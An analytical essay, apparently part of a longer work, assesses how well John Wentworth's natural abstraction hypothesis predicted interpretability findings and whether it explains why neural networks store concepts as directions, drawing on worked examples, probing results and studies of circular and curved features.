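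The photograph is such valuable evidence because it would have been very unlikely if the claim were false. A match between the features of two language models trained on similar text is weaker evidence, because someone who thinks that features just reflect the data would also expect it. A defender who would have dismissed a mismatch can't make much of that match, so the symmetry complaint has force for these models. It has less force for systems that differ in senses, data and goals. Defenders deserve more credit for a match between those systems, as long as they say beforehand which systems are capable enough to count, and judge capability by what the systems can do rather than by whether their concepts resemble ours.

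The hypothesis could still clearly fail on the defender's terms. A system could in principle avoid natural abstractions by brute force, for example by simulating everything down to the quantum level, but only with exponentially more computation or data. It would therefore count against the hypothesis if a machine dealt with everyday objects as competently as a person does, without that extra computation or data, while using concepts that group things differently from ours.

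## What had abstraction theorists predicted before the findings arrived?

Most of the findings used to argue for vindication appeared, at least in early form, before the theory did. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues showed that arithmetic on word vectors can solve analogies. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result whose closest other word is "queen". In 2015 Yixuan Li and colleagues trained one image network several times from different random starting weights, and found that some features reappeared reliably across the copies while others did not. In 2018 David Bau and colleagues found units for trees in an image generator and could remove trees from its pictures by switching those units off. In March 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues speculated that features correspond to directions and that analogous features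 form in different models.

When Wentworth began to publish on abstraction, a few months before Olah's article, other people had already reported that networks store some concepts as directions and that separately trained networks share some features. He can't have predicted either finding, but he could still explain them and forecast how far they would extend. His attempts to do so are scattered across posts, comment threads and an interview, nearly all from before Bricken and colleagues published their dictionaries in late 2023.

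### An explanation for tree neurons

The central document is *Alignment By Default*, which Wentworth posted in August 2020. He asks whether AI could end up with human values even if developers keep working much as they do now. To answer that, he has to explain what it would mean for a network to have learned human values, and he starts with the simpler example of trees.

A simulation that tracked every molecule in a forest would contain all the information about the trees and predict the forest as well as anything could, but none of its variables would stand for a tree. Finding the trees would require a complicated rule for picking out the right molecules. Wentworth calls such a rule an embedding. In many neural networks, he writes, the embedding of "tree" is simple. It is one neuron, one channel (a group of neurons that detect the same pattern across an image), or a direction in the activation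 space of a few neurons.

He then asks why. Training for prediction can't be the whole explanation, since the molecular simulation predicts perfectly and has no simple embedding of trees. The networks must have some special property, but it can't be very special, because the same thing happens with a reasonable variety of architectures and datasets. His answer is that "tree" is a natural abstraction. Noise wipes out most of the detail about a tree before it can affect anything far away, and a limited network lacks the capacity to track that detail anyway, so it uses the summary that survives.

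This is accommodation: Wentworth openly starts from a known fact about networks and offers the theory as its explanation, so linear features were partly an input to the theory. But the argument about noise and limited capacity doesn't depend on anyone having looked inside a network, and Wentworth could have reached it from gases and gearboxes alone. On Worrall's test of whether the theorist needed the fact, the theory may therefore deserve some credit for the fact that networks represent trees. It deserves none for the format of the representation, because nothing about noise or distance favours a neuron, a channel or a direction over some messier arrangement, and the post lists the three without preferring any of them.

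### The 70% forecast

In the post, Wentworth also said he expected real systems with strong predictive power to use natural abstractions internally for the foreseeable future. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction, including neural networks, would end up with a simple embedding of human values.

Wentworth argues that human values could be a natural abstraction even though evolution assembled them from whatever happened to help our ancestors reproduce. His reason is that evolution assembled trees just as haphazardly, and "tree" is still a natural abstraction. He thinks humans have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. The concept "human" summarises a lot of information, which divides approximately into components, and values are one of them.

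The reason he gives for the 70% is "the remarkable track record of hackish systems learning natural abstractions in practice". He was therefore partly extrapolating from the findings that his forecast might later seem to predict. He adds that even if natural abstraction is the wrong way to think about the subject, he would still see a reasonable chance that human values have a simple embedding, because networks plainly have simple embeddings of many other complicated things.

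That is candid, but it limits how much a success could support the theory. Suppose he would have put the chance of finding the embedding at 80% if the theory was right and 50% if it was wrong. Finding it would then have a likelihood ratio of only 1.6, which would raise someone's confidence in the theory from 50% to about 62%.

The remaining probabilities in the post concern what happens after the embedding exists. Developers would train the system further on data about what people want. Such data always represent human values imperfectly, and a system that learned to match them exactly would learn their flaws too. Wentworth hopes the data would be too noisy for this, so that the system would do best by using the model of human values it already had. The data would have to be accurate enough to point to human values but too noisy to reveal the process that produced the data, and he concedes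 that such data may not exist. He gives this step a 10–20% chance of working. Multiplied by the 70% chance that the embedding exists, that makes 7–14%, in line with his overall estimate of about 10% in the short term and roughly half that in the long term. A failure at this later stage would be little evidence about abstraction.

Wentworth later said that almost everyone he had talked to about the post had missed the distinction between human values and their inputs, which are the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people. He was confident that the inputs are natural abstractions, but much less confident about values themselves, because they vary far more across cultures than the category "tree" does. In a December 2021 comment, he explained that his 70% estimate was for the claim about inputs together with the natural abstraction hypothesis, and that he would now say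 at least 85%.

This is hard to reconcile with the post, whose summary attaches the 70% to simple embeddings of human values. Anyone recording the prediction in August 2020 would have written down a different claim from the one Wentworth says he meant. The narrower claim is also much safer, since trees were already the standard example of something networks represent. But he did not adopt it in response to later findings. His April 2021 research plan, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, already describes the concepts that people care about as inputs to human values, more than two years before Bricken and colleagues published their dictionaries.

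Either version would be hard to score as a prediction. In the post, Wentworth doubts that researchers would recognise an embedding of human values if they saw one, because nobody knows what type of mathematical object to look for. One commenter pointed out that a model trained on human language will have formed some concept to go with the phrase "human values", since the phrase appears many times in its training text. Finding a direction for that concept would show that the model had learned how people use the phrase, which we could have expected without any theory of abstraction.

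### What Wentworth said about GPT-3

A few weeks before *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth discussed the same question in a comment thread about GPT-3 and sounded much less optimistic. He wrote that language models like GPT-3 should have no trouble learning some model with human values embedded in it, but that the embedding would not necessarily be simple. He thought the model might use lower-level components that together happen to implement human values, and that there wouldn't just be a neuron that lights up when people have their values met.

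"Not necessarily simple" doesn't strictly contradict a 70% chance of "simple", but the thread gives a reason for doubt that the August post mostly sets aside. Wentworth thought that the level of abstraction a system uses depends on a trade-off between computing power and accuracy. For a system with little computing power that learns to label photographs of koalas, the concept "koala" is a good shortcut. With more computing power, it could predict the labels better by modelling the physical process that produces them, including the labellers' mistakes. He was fairly certain that a system trained purely to predict would stop using concepts like "koala" once it had enough computing power, but nobody knew how much was enough.

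So the thread predicts that human-like concepts will appear in systems of moderate power and disappear in systems of enormous power. Without a date or a size, this prediction fits almost any result. If the large language models of the following years had been full of alien concepts, Wentworth could have said that they were already too powerful to have human-like ones. The August post commits to more. It says that real systems won't come anywhere near the capacity of a low-level physics model any time soon, which makes the theory much easier to test against later networks.

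Another reply in the GPT-3 thread, evidently also by Wentworth, comes closest to predicting feature universality. To reuse work done on one model when a newer one comes out, it proposes finding an internal concept in the first model, working out which pattern in the world it represents, and then looking for the matching concept in the second. If the first model has learned a real pattern, better models should have some structure corresponding to it, since otherwise they would predict worse wherever the pattern applies. Olah and colleagues had published their universality claim four months earlier, so the idea was not new, but the reply gives a reason to expect universality in future models as well as existing ones. The prediction is still fairly weak, because "some structure" could be almost anything.

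### The abstraction thermometer

In his April 2021 plan, Wentworth aimed to replace this kind of argument with measurement. He acknowledged that nobody yet had the tools to test the hypothesis, and he set aside at least six months to build them, with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund.

The plan's three types of experiment, one for each sub-claim, all depended on some way to calculate the abstractions of a simulated system. The final goal was an algorithm that could examine any environment and list its abstractions in a standard format, which Wentworth called a thermometer for abstractions. The ultimate test would be to run it on the real world and see whether people recognised the abstractions it listed. Interpretability researchers could also have used such a list, drawn up beforehand, to check networks for those concepts. Without one, the claim that networks contain natural abstractions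 is vague, because nobody can say which concepts qualify. One reader of the plan complained that it didn't explain what would count as success or failure, which the thermometer would have settled.

Wentworth published a first experiment within days, under the title *Computing Natural Abstractions: Linear Approximation*. The word "linear" describes the simulated world. The experiment involved no neural network, so it was not an early version of the linear representation hypothesis, although the title sounds like one.

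That world consisted of 50,000 variables, each a randomly weighted sum of a few others plus random noise. Wentworth picked two neighbourhoods of about 110 variables each, far apart in the network, and asked how much of the first was relevant to the second. Because all the noise was Gaussian (it followed the bell curve), covariances captured every dependence between variables, so he could count the non-zero singular values of the covariance matrix between the two neighbourhoods. That count is the number of separate weighted sums that carry information from one to the other.

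A small made-up case shows how this works. Let X1 and X2 be independent variables with variance 1, and let two distant variables depend on them like this:

Y1 = X1 + X2 + noise

Y2 = 2(X1 + X2) + noise

X1 and X2 each have a covariance of 1 with Y1 and 2 with Y2. Both rows of the matrix are therefore (1, 2), and its singular values are √10 and 0. Because only one is non-zero, a single number, the sum X1 + X2, contains everything about the first pair that is relevant to the second.

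In the large network, somewhere between 3 and 10 of about 110 dimensions mattered, depending on how one counts. When Wentworth compared the first neighbourhood with a different distant one, two of the three main dimensions stayed the same. These results support abstractability in an artificial world. They couldn't test human-compatibility, because people have no concepts for the parts of a random network. They also have no bearing on how neural networks store concepts, since the summaries were weighted sums only because Wentworth had built a world in which everything is a weighted sum.

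Wentworth had hoped to reach more realistic systems by treating them as approximately linear over small regions. By September 2021, in an update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he called this approach a nonstarter because of chaos, which in his account explains much of why detail gets lost. In a chaotic system, a trajectory moves far away and eventually returns close to where it began. Someone who examines only a small region can see how fast nearby trajectories separate there, but not what happens to them outside it, and so can't tell which information survives in the end.

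Even writing an abstraction down was hard. Wentworth's example is the relation between patches of wood in one part of a chair and patches in another. If one part had 50 patches, each with 10 possible states (these numbers are illustrative, not Wentworth's), a full table of probabilities for that part alone would need 10⁵⁰ entries.

So Wentworth went back to theory, where his main result was the Telephone Theorem, named after the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. The theorem concerns a chain of variables in which each depends only on the one before. Information about the first variable can never grow along the chain, and it can't fall below zero, so it must level off. From then on, each variable must pass on all the information that is left. In the long run, information is either perfectly conserved or lost, and Wentworth argued that the surviving information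 is carried by quantities that are exactly equal from one variable to the next. This is close to the condition for an exact natural latent, where some function of one observable always equals some function of the other.

The theorem was useful because finding such quantities means solving equations, which is generally much easier than computing the sums over noise that had blocked the original plan. Wentworth felt very close to his first big milestone, a program that takes in a simulation and returns its natural abstractions. When a reader of the update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* asked how he planned to run the experiments, he said he would post the details later.

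### More predictions, fewer tests

In the December 2021 thread where he raised his estimate to 85%, Wentworth also considered concepts that people don't have. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but would recognise it as a distinct thing on first seeing it. Similarly, he expected people to be capable of using an AI's unfamiliar concepts, at least until the hardware became huge. This is a good prediction because it covers the features that researchers can't yet label. He would be wrong if a network of moderate size relied on many features that people couldn't use however long they studied them.

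The same comment shows how easily a defender of the hypothesis can accommodate contrary evidence. Image classifiers of the time relied more on texture than on shape, whereas people rely mostly on shape. Wentworth replied that these were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, so one would expect them to favour repeating patterns. That explanation is sensible, but a few lines earlier he had written that data should completely swamp the effect of a learner's prior assumptions, for an extremely wide range of priors. If a common architecture can bias a network toward texture despite an enormous set of training photographs, then data don't always swamp the prior.

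In May 2022, Wentworth explicitly linked the natural abstraction hypothesis to interpretability in an interview with Daniel Filan for episode 15 of the podcast AXRP. He said that if the hypothesis holds, we'd expect to find representations of natural abstractions inside neural networks. Filan added, "If we're good enough at looking", and Wentworth agreed that it would take the right mathematics and knowing how to use it. Given that condition, finding such representations would support the hypothesis, but failing to find them could always mean that the searchers weren't good enough yet.

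Filan also asked which agents the hypothesis covers. Wentworth answered that his mathematics didn't address the question yet. He granted that a system could in principle behave optimally while scrambling its inputs and unscrambling them just before output, so that everything in between looks like pure noise. Good performance therefore doesn't guarantee recognisable concepts. He expected such concepts to come from an additional pressure toward strategies that keep working when the data change a little. In 2022 the step from "the world has natural abstractions" to "networks will contain them" still depended on a conjecture about training.

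In March 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long review of the theory, having checked their understanding with Wentworth. They thought the subject important but were worried that nobody had run major empirical tests, almost two years after a project whose whole purpose was to make them possible. In April, September and December of 2021, Wentworth had sounded optimistic about running experiments soon. The reviewers also suspected that ordinary interpretability research was already making progress on whether networks converge, and they weren't sure that the theory was much closer to a test than two years earlier.

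Wentworth answered that he had run some fairly simple experiments the previous summer on networks trained to read handwritten digits. He said he runs experiments to help him find the right answer, not to convince outsiders. He said he had plenty of evidence for a rough version of natural abstraction, though not all of it was in a form that others could check. For the details he was still working out, it was hard to know whether an experiment measured the right thing. The reviewers had also objected to his describing it as basically proven that the information relevant at a distance is low-dimensional, when no theorem covered the "low-dimensional" part. He agreed that he had been overexcited.

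This is a defensible way to choose one's next piece of work, and Wentworth raises the same worry about measurement when results favour him. But it leaves everyone else without a test. The rest of us can't treat evidence that only he can assess as a successful prediction, though it may justify his own confidence.

### How much of this was foresight?

| Date | Claim | How it stands as a prediction |
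|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Better models will have some structure matching any real pattern that an earlier model learned | A prediction, but close to what Olah and colleagues had already proposed |
| August 2020 | Networks have simple embeddings of "tree" because it is a natural abstraction | Accommodation |
| August 2020 | Strong predictive systems will go on using natural abstractions for the foreseeable future | A prediction that fits later work on language models |
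| August 2020 | 70% chance of a simple embedding of human values | A prediction, too loosely worded to score |
| April 2021 | A small summary carries what is relevant far away | A prediction that Wentworth checked in a random linear world, with no realistic test by 2023 |
| December 2021 | People will be able to use the unfamiliar concepts that AI learns | A prediction, still open |
| May 2022 | Researchers will find natural abstractions inside networks, given the right mathematics | A prediction with an excuse built in |

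Wentworth deserves most credit for the third row. In the summer of 2020, the best examples of recognisable concepts inside networks came from image models. Large language models were new, and Yudkowsky thought it very unlikely that the contents of GPT-3 would translate well into human thinking. Wentworth publicly predicted that the pattern would extend to a broad class of predictive systems and to concepts much more abstract than trees, and so far it has. Bricken and colleagues found recognisable features in a small language model in 2023, and a year later researchers at Anthropic extracted directions for concepts as abstract as deception and flattery from a large commercial one. These findings fit Wentworth's 2020 view better than Yudkowsky's.

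But that person would have done about equally well by ignoring the theory and assuming that the patterns researchers had seen in image networks would continue. Olah had already suggested in 2019, without relying on theorems about information at a distance, that AI systems would learn increasingly human-like abstractions, at least up to a point. Wentworth himself used the track record of existing networks to arrive at 70%. His forecasts therefore favour the theory over the view that networks are alien inside, but they barely favour it over simple extrapolation.

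To do better than extrapolation, the theory would have to predict which concepts a network will represent simply. It gives some guidance on this. A commenter on *Alignment By Default* observed that people and image networks both seem to have a concept of trees, while neither seems to have one for "head or thumb but not any other body part". Wentworth called this a great example, but nobody would have got it wrong, even without a theory. A more impressive forecast would have named a concept that people don't have and predicted that a network trained on a particular environment would learn it. Wentworth would have needed the thermometer to make such a forecast.

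## Does abstraction theory explain why concepts are stored as directions?

When Wentworth explained tree neurons in 2020, he listed three forms that the concept might take inside a network (a neuron, a channel or a direction) and gave no reason to prefer any of them. The mathematics that he and Lorell developed later doesn't supply a reason either. Mediation and redundancy involve only entropies and mutual information, which depend on how probable the values of a latent are and not on how anyone writes those values down. If g is an invertible function, meaning one that loses no information, then

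H(g(L) | X1) = H(L | X1) and I(X1; X2 | g(L)) = I(X1; X2 | L),

because anyone who knows g(L) can work out L. So every invertible re-encoding of a natural latent is also a natural latent.

### One latent in three formats

Take the earlier example, in which X1 = (A, B, N1) and X2 = (A, B, N2) share the two fair bits A and B. Suppose a network stores the pair as a single number:

00 → 0, 11 → 1, 01 → 2, 10 → 3.

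This only relabels the four values of (A, B), so both conditions still hold exactly. But as the number runs from 0 to 3, A runs 0, 1, 0, 1 and B runs 0, 1, 1, 0, so no threshold separates the 1s from the 0s for either bit. A linear probe can only set a threshold on a weighted sum, so it gets at most three of the four cases right for each bit. It can perfectly detect whether A and B differ, which few people would think to ask, because they match at 0 and 1 and differ at 2 and 3.

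Another format gives each of the four pairs its own axis, so that 00 becomes (1, 0, 0, 0), 01 becomes (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on. A probe can now read everything. For example, it gets A by adding the coordinates for 10 and 11. But A has no single direction, because changing A from 0 to 1 moves the activations along one line when B is 0 and along a perpendicular line when B is 1. The table compares these formats with the obvious one, which uses one coordinate for A and another for B.

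| Format | Best probe accuracy for A | For B | For whether A and B differ | Cosine between A's direction when B = 0 and when B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two coordinates | 100% | 100% | 75% | 1 |
| One scrambled number | 75% | 75% | 100% | −1 |
| Four separate axes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

All three rows contain the same natural latent. The four-axis row also shows that calling a concept linear can mean two different things. A probe trained on every case reads A perfectly, but a probe trained only on cases where B is 0 would do no better than chance when B is 1, because it would have learned a direction along which the B = 1 cases don't vary.

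Scrambling concepts like this doesn't rule out useful computation, since cryptographers can calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it. A defender of the theory could fairly object that nobody expects a network to scramble its concepts. But if real networks avoid such formats, the reasons must have to do with how they compute and learn, which are not part of the definition of a natural latent.

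### What Wentworth says about directions

In their 2023 review, Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that Wentworth's results didn't address how minds encode abstractions. Wentworth replied that he totally agreed and that encoding had been his main work for the past month. In the same exchange, he said that one can represent each local patch of the world differently without changing the information, and that these choices don't matter for natural abstraction. This suits his purposes, because he wants to know when two agents can translate each other's concepts, which shouldn't require a shared format. But if the format makes no difference to the theory, the theory can't predict that concepts will be stored as directions.

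In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, posted that December, Wentworth went further and warned against assuming that directions are the basic units. He thinks researchers find neurons that respond to several unrelated things because they chose neurons as the units. He listed directions in activation space as another such guess. In each case, he wrote, somebody chooses a structure that is simple to measure and treats it as the natural unit of representation, though he allowed that some choices are probably better than others. He compared this to modelling a network as a decision tree, finding that the tree has to be ridiculously large, and concluding that the network is hopelessly complicated.

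Wentworth still saw this gap two years later. In the 2025 edition of *The Plan*, he wrote that natural latents reveal much about which information has to travel from place to place, but "a lot less about how to represent it". He listed the question of which representations are natural among the next bottlenecks.

Wentworth doesn't claim linearity as a success for his theory, and others shouldn't either. Whatever makes networks store concepts as directions would presumably do so whether or not the world has natural abstractions, so the finding leaves the theory about as probable as before.

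### A format that the next layer can read

The simplest explanation for linearity is that it suits the way neurons compute. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, adds a constant and applies a simple non-linear function. Nelson Elhage and colleagues argued in 2022 that a neuron can therefore pick out a linearly represented feature in a single step, which it couldn't do if the feature were stored another way.

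The two-bit example shows what the other formats can cost. If A has its own coordinate, a neuron reads it by giving that coordinate a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0. If the network has only the scrambled number n, it has to compute something like

A = n − 2 ReLU(n − 1) + 2 ReLU(n − 2),

which gives 0, 1, 0, 1 for n = 0, 1, 2, 3. This takes an extra layer of neurons. A network has a limited number of layers, so training should favour formats that don't use them up on unscrambling.

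Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, point out that Elhage's argument supports only half of what people usually mean by the linear representation hypothesis. The half it supports is *linear accessibility*, the claim that a weighted sum of the activations recovers each feature to within a small error. The other half is *linear representation*, the claim that the activations are a sum of vectors, one per feature, each scaled by the strength of its feature. The four-axis format satisfies the first claim but not the second, since a probe can read both A and B from it, but the activations are not a sum of one vector for A and one for B.

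The distinction affects how much a layer can hold. Suppose a layer stores m features in superposition, with at most k active at a time. If later layers could decode the features by any method, a number of neurons proportional to k log(m/k) would be enough. Garg and colleagues proved that linear decoding requires at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) neurons, and that on the order of k² log m are enough. Doubling k therefore roughly doubles the neurons needed in the first case and comes close to quadrupling them in the second. Even with linear decoding, the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its number of neurons, with k fixed.

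These results also make it less clear what "the direction" of a concept is, because the direction that a feature adds to the activations can differ from the direction used to read it out. Each feature's read-out direction needs to be nearly perpendicular to the directions that other features add.

This argument applies to any feature, whether or not the world makes it natural. Garg and colleagues count any function that assigns numbers to texts as a feature, including whether a passage is about dogs and whether it contains a prime number of letters. If later layers needed the second feature, a linear format would help just as much.

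### Predicting the next word

Training won't necessarily find a format just because it is useful. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) tried to show that training does lead models that predict the next token to store concepts as directions. They assume that a list of yes-or-no concepts underlies text. A context such as "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles some of the concepts (the next word refers to royalty) and leaves others open (whether the ruler is male or female). The settled concepts determine the probabilities of the open ones, and a full set of answers determines a single next word, here "king" or "queen". The model turns the context into a vector f and each possible word into a vector g, and gives each word a probability proportional to exp(f · g).

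From this we can see why the vector from "queen" to "king" might be parallel to the vector from "woman" to "man". The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of "king" and "queen" is f · (g_king − g_queen), because everything else cancels. Suppose that in contexts which leave the person's sex open, the odds of male against female are the same whatever the other concepts are. Then for every such context

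f · (g_king − g_queen) = f · (g_man − g_woman).

The two differences are therefore equal along every direction that these contexts span. Jiang and colleagues prove this for any concept whose odds behave this way, which includes every concept if the concepts are independent of one another.

Real concepts are seldom independent, so a second argument relies on gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights in the direction that reduces its error fastest. Some contexts completely rule out a value of a concept. To push the probability of the wrong word toward zero, the model has to make the dot product with the context very large, and increasing it further always reduces the error a little more. Earlier work on classification had shown that gradient descent then settles on the direction that separates the two kinds of context by the widest margin.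 This direction depends on the contexts and not on the pair of words, so the vectors for different pairs line up. The proof covers a simplified part of the training problem in which the context vectors stay fixed. A further theorem lets both sets of vectors change, but assumes that they start out perpendicular and equally long.

Jiang and colleagues then ran simulations with three to seven concepts, choosing at random which concepts depend on which and how strongly. The average cosine between a concept's directions in different settings ranged from 0.97 to nearly 1. They also measured how activations in LLaMA-2, a language model Meta released in 2023, differ between translations of the same sentences, such as French and Spanish versions, and compared these differences with directions for 27 concepts taken from pairs of words. Matching concepts aligned better than unrelated ones, though less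 closely than in the simulations.

The simulations make it hard to credit abstraction theory with explaining linearity. Nothing in them is far apart, and there is no noise to wipe out irrelevant detail. When the concepts are independent, knowing all the others doesn't help recover a given one. If we treat the concepts as the parts of the system, no natural latent over them carries any information, yet the theorem still gives each concept a direction. Finding a direction for a concept therefore doesn't by itself show that the concept is natural.

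### Same latents, different tasks

Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, attribute linearity to the variety of tasks a network learns. They started with five numbers, which could stand for properties of a berry such as its colour and shape. One network scrambled these numbers into a code with nearly 200 effective dimensions, in which only about 4% of the units responded to any one input. A second network received this code and learned a set of yes-or-no tasks. Each task was to decide which side of a randomly placed flat boundary the five numbers fell on.

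Johnston and Fusi tested whether the second network had unscrambled the numbers by training a simple classifier on the network's activations for half of the possible inputs and testing it on the other half. The classifier succeeds only if the relevant direction is much the same in both halves. After training on one or two tasks, the network kept little beyond the answers. When the network was trained on eight tasks, the classifier's accuracy on the second half passed 90%. A stricter test, recovering a variable's value and not just its sign, gave an r² above 0.8 with nine tasks (1 is a perfect score).

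Their explanation is that the output layer can only combine activations linearly, so the layer before it works best when it represents all the answers linearly at once. If the answers to fifteen tasks all follow in a simple way from the same five variables, the network doesn't need a separate dimension for each task. Once there are at least as many tasks as variables, the network benefits from recovering the variables and using them for every task.

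Johnston and Fusi then changed the tasks but kept the same five latent variables. They divided the space of possible inputs into a grid of cells and randomly assigned each cell to "yes" or "no". The answers still depended on the five variables, but in a jumbled way, and the network no longer developed a strongly linear code for them. As in the argument about the two bits, the latents were the same in both conditions, so they can't explain why the linear format appeared in only one.

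### How consistent is a direction?

The direction for a concept usually varies somewhat with the context. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) calculated how much it varies in networks simple enough to solve exactly. The networks learn about objects with two properties, shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). Yang and colleagues measure linearity by the cosine between the shape direction for red objects and the shape direction for blue ones, shown in the last column of the table above. They call this measure "abstraction", a neuroscience term unrelated to Wentworth's theory.

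The answer depends on how strongly shape and colour interact in the data. Let ν be the strength of the interaction divided by the strength of shape on its own. In the two-coordinate format from the table, ν is 0, and in the four-axis format it is 1. Write νx for the interaction in the inputs and νy for the interaction in the targets, which are the outputs that the network learns to produce. For a linear network with one hidden layer, the cosine after long training is

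α = (1 − √(νx νy)) / (1 + √(νx νy)).

If either the inputs or the targets have no interaction, α is 1 and the shape direction is perfectly consistent. If instead the inputs come in the four-axis format (νx = 1) and the targets contain a slight interaction (νy = 0.04), the square root is 0.2 and α = 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67. With four hidden layers, the formula for deeper networks gives about 0.86, because additional layers bring the format of the final hidden layer closer to that of the targets, which have a cosine of 0.92.

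With very small starting weights, the cosine can also come close to 1 during training and stay there for a long time, even if it eventually settles at a lower value. Yang and colleagues proved that two common types of non-linear function between layers can weaken a concept's alignment but never strengthen it. They checked this in Gemma 4, an open language model from Google, by replacing the non-linear function in one block with a function that leaves its input unchanged. The directions for all 18 bilingual concepts they tested, such as English–Spanish, became more consistent, but the accuracy of probes on new cases rose by only about one percentage point on average.

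The exact solutions cover only two binary concepts, and the results for non-linear networks assume a single, infinitely wide hidden layer. But small networks trained on pictures of coloured shapes followed the predicted trends for depth and starting weights, so the conclusions apply beyond the cases that can be solved exactly.

Depth, starting weights and activation functions are properties of the network. The geometry of the data comes partly from the world, and abstraction theory might contribute something there. But mediation and redundancy don't determine ν, because the two-coordinate and four-axis formats contain the same natural latent, yet ν is 0 in one and 1 in the other.

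### Some features, or nearly all?

Each of these accounts gives a reason why networks would store many concepts as directions, but none shows that networks store nearly everything this way. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguished these claims as the weak and strong versions of the linear representation hypothesis in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). He thought that considerable evidence supported the weak version but that the strong one was much more speculative, since finding many directions doesn't show that networks contain little else.

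Smith also doubted that everything a network learns must correspond to a feature. A chess program could move its knights correctly without a direction that represents the rule for knight moves, because the rule could be implicit in the combined behaviour of many small circuits. In a later review of *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, he decided that he should have been confident enough to title it "is wrong".

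The best-known exceptions to the strong version are circles. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for features that need more than one dimension and can't be split into simpler parts that are independent of each other or never active together. In GPT-2 and the larger Mistral 7B, they found that the days of the week and the months of the year each form a circle in calendar order.

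A circle suits the calendar better than a line. On a line from Monday to Sunday, the two ends are far apart even though Monday comes right after Sunday. On a circle, moving forward two days is a rotation of about 103 degrees from any starting day. Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circle by asking them questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 questions about months correctly but only 29 of 49 about weekdays. Mistral 7B answered 125 of the month questions and 31 of the weekday questions correctly. The researchers then moved a model's internal point from one day or month to another on the circle and replaced the rest of the activations with their average. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer would have.

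A linear probe could easily fail to reveal this. A straight line can separate any one of seven equally spaced points on a circle from the other six, so a probe for "Monday" would work perfectly and appear to confirm that Monday has its own direction. The probe would show that Monday is readable, but not that the model does its arithmetic with the angle.

Engels and colleagues accept that their circles are linear in a looser sense, since each lies in a flat subspace, though one with two dimensions instead of one. They also found few circles. When they ranked 1,000 clusters of dictionary directions from GPT-2 by how strongly each resembled an irreducible feature, the clusters for days, months and years came 9th, 28th and 15th, but they could interpret few of the other high-ranking clusters. They couldn't tell whether such features are rare or their method was missing them.

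By 2026, researchers were describing curved structure as common. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, study concepts that lie on manifolds (curved surfaces with few dimensions) rather than along independent directions. *The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, cites nearly forty studies going back to 2018 and calls the evidence for curved structure "abundant and undeniable". Goodfire's *Neural Geometry* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B contains a general-purpose addition module that works on circular representations of numbers. It also reports that researchers can change a model's behaviour more cleanly by moving its activations along a curve than by pushing them in a straight line.

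Even forty studies don't establish what share of a network's concepts are curved. They are evidence against the strong version of the hypothesis, but not against the weak one. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* still recommends direction-based methods as useful tools for people who keep the methods' limits in mind. Goodfire has also developed a method for finding whole subspaces instead of single lines.

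The circles fit Wentworth's 2023 warning rather well. Someone who uses only straight directions may need many of them to cover a single circle, much as someone who uses only decision trees may need an enormous tree. Wentworth deserves some credit for this, though he didn't say what the better units would be. It's harder to see how the circles could support natural latents. A line and a curved surface with few dimensions are both low-dimensional summaries, so a defender of the theory could accept either, in which case neither is evidence for it.

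The definition also leaves out the order of the days, which is what makes the circle interesting. Seven days can be arranged at seven points on a circle in 5,040 ways, and only 14 of them keep the days in calendar order, clockwise or anticlockwise. All 5,040 carry the same information about which day it is. The order matters because of how one day leads to the next, and in the 2025 edition of *The Plan* Wentworth names the laws that relate high-level variables as another subject that natural latents do little to explain.

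Researchers can predict the geometry of a network's activations. As Engels and colleagues note, Adam Shai and others worked out in 2024 that a transformer trained on the output of a simple random process should arrange its activations in a fractal pattern, and then found that pattern. They had a theory of what such a network needs to keep track of and how its activations would represent it. Abstraction theory would need a similar account before a line or a circle could count as evidence for it.

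### Could abstraction theory supply the concepts?

The best defence of abstraction theory is that the competing explanations all take the concepts as given. Jiang and colleagues assume a list of yes-or-no concepts, Johnston and Fusi choose five variables, and Yang and colleagues choose shape and colour. Their theories explain why a network would store these concepts as directions, but not why it would learn these concepts rather than others. Perhaps abstraction theory explains which concepts a network learns, and the theories of learning explain why it stores them as directions.

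A small change to the two-bit example shows how this could work. Divide the system into four parts instead of two, each with its own noise bit:

X1 = (A, N1), X2 = (A, N2), X3 = (B, N3), X4 = (B, N4).

A is now a natural latent over the first two parts, and B is a natural latent over the last two. Whether A and B differ is not a natural latent over either pair of parts, because someone who sees only one part has a full bit of uncertainty about it. So with four parts, the theory gives a reason to treat A and B as separate concepts, while with two it gave no reason to prefer (A, B) to (A, A xor B). Wentworth's 2025 post describes a similar method for an electronic circuit, in which looking for summaries that are natural over different chunks of the circuit helps to identify the separate wires and transistors.

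Combined with a theory of learning, the theory of natural latents predicts that a network trained on the four-part system should develop consistent directions for A and for B, and should be less likely to develop one for whether they differ. Neither theory predicts this alone, since natural latents don't determine the format in which a network stores concepts, and theories of learning don't determine which concepts it learns.

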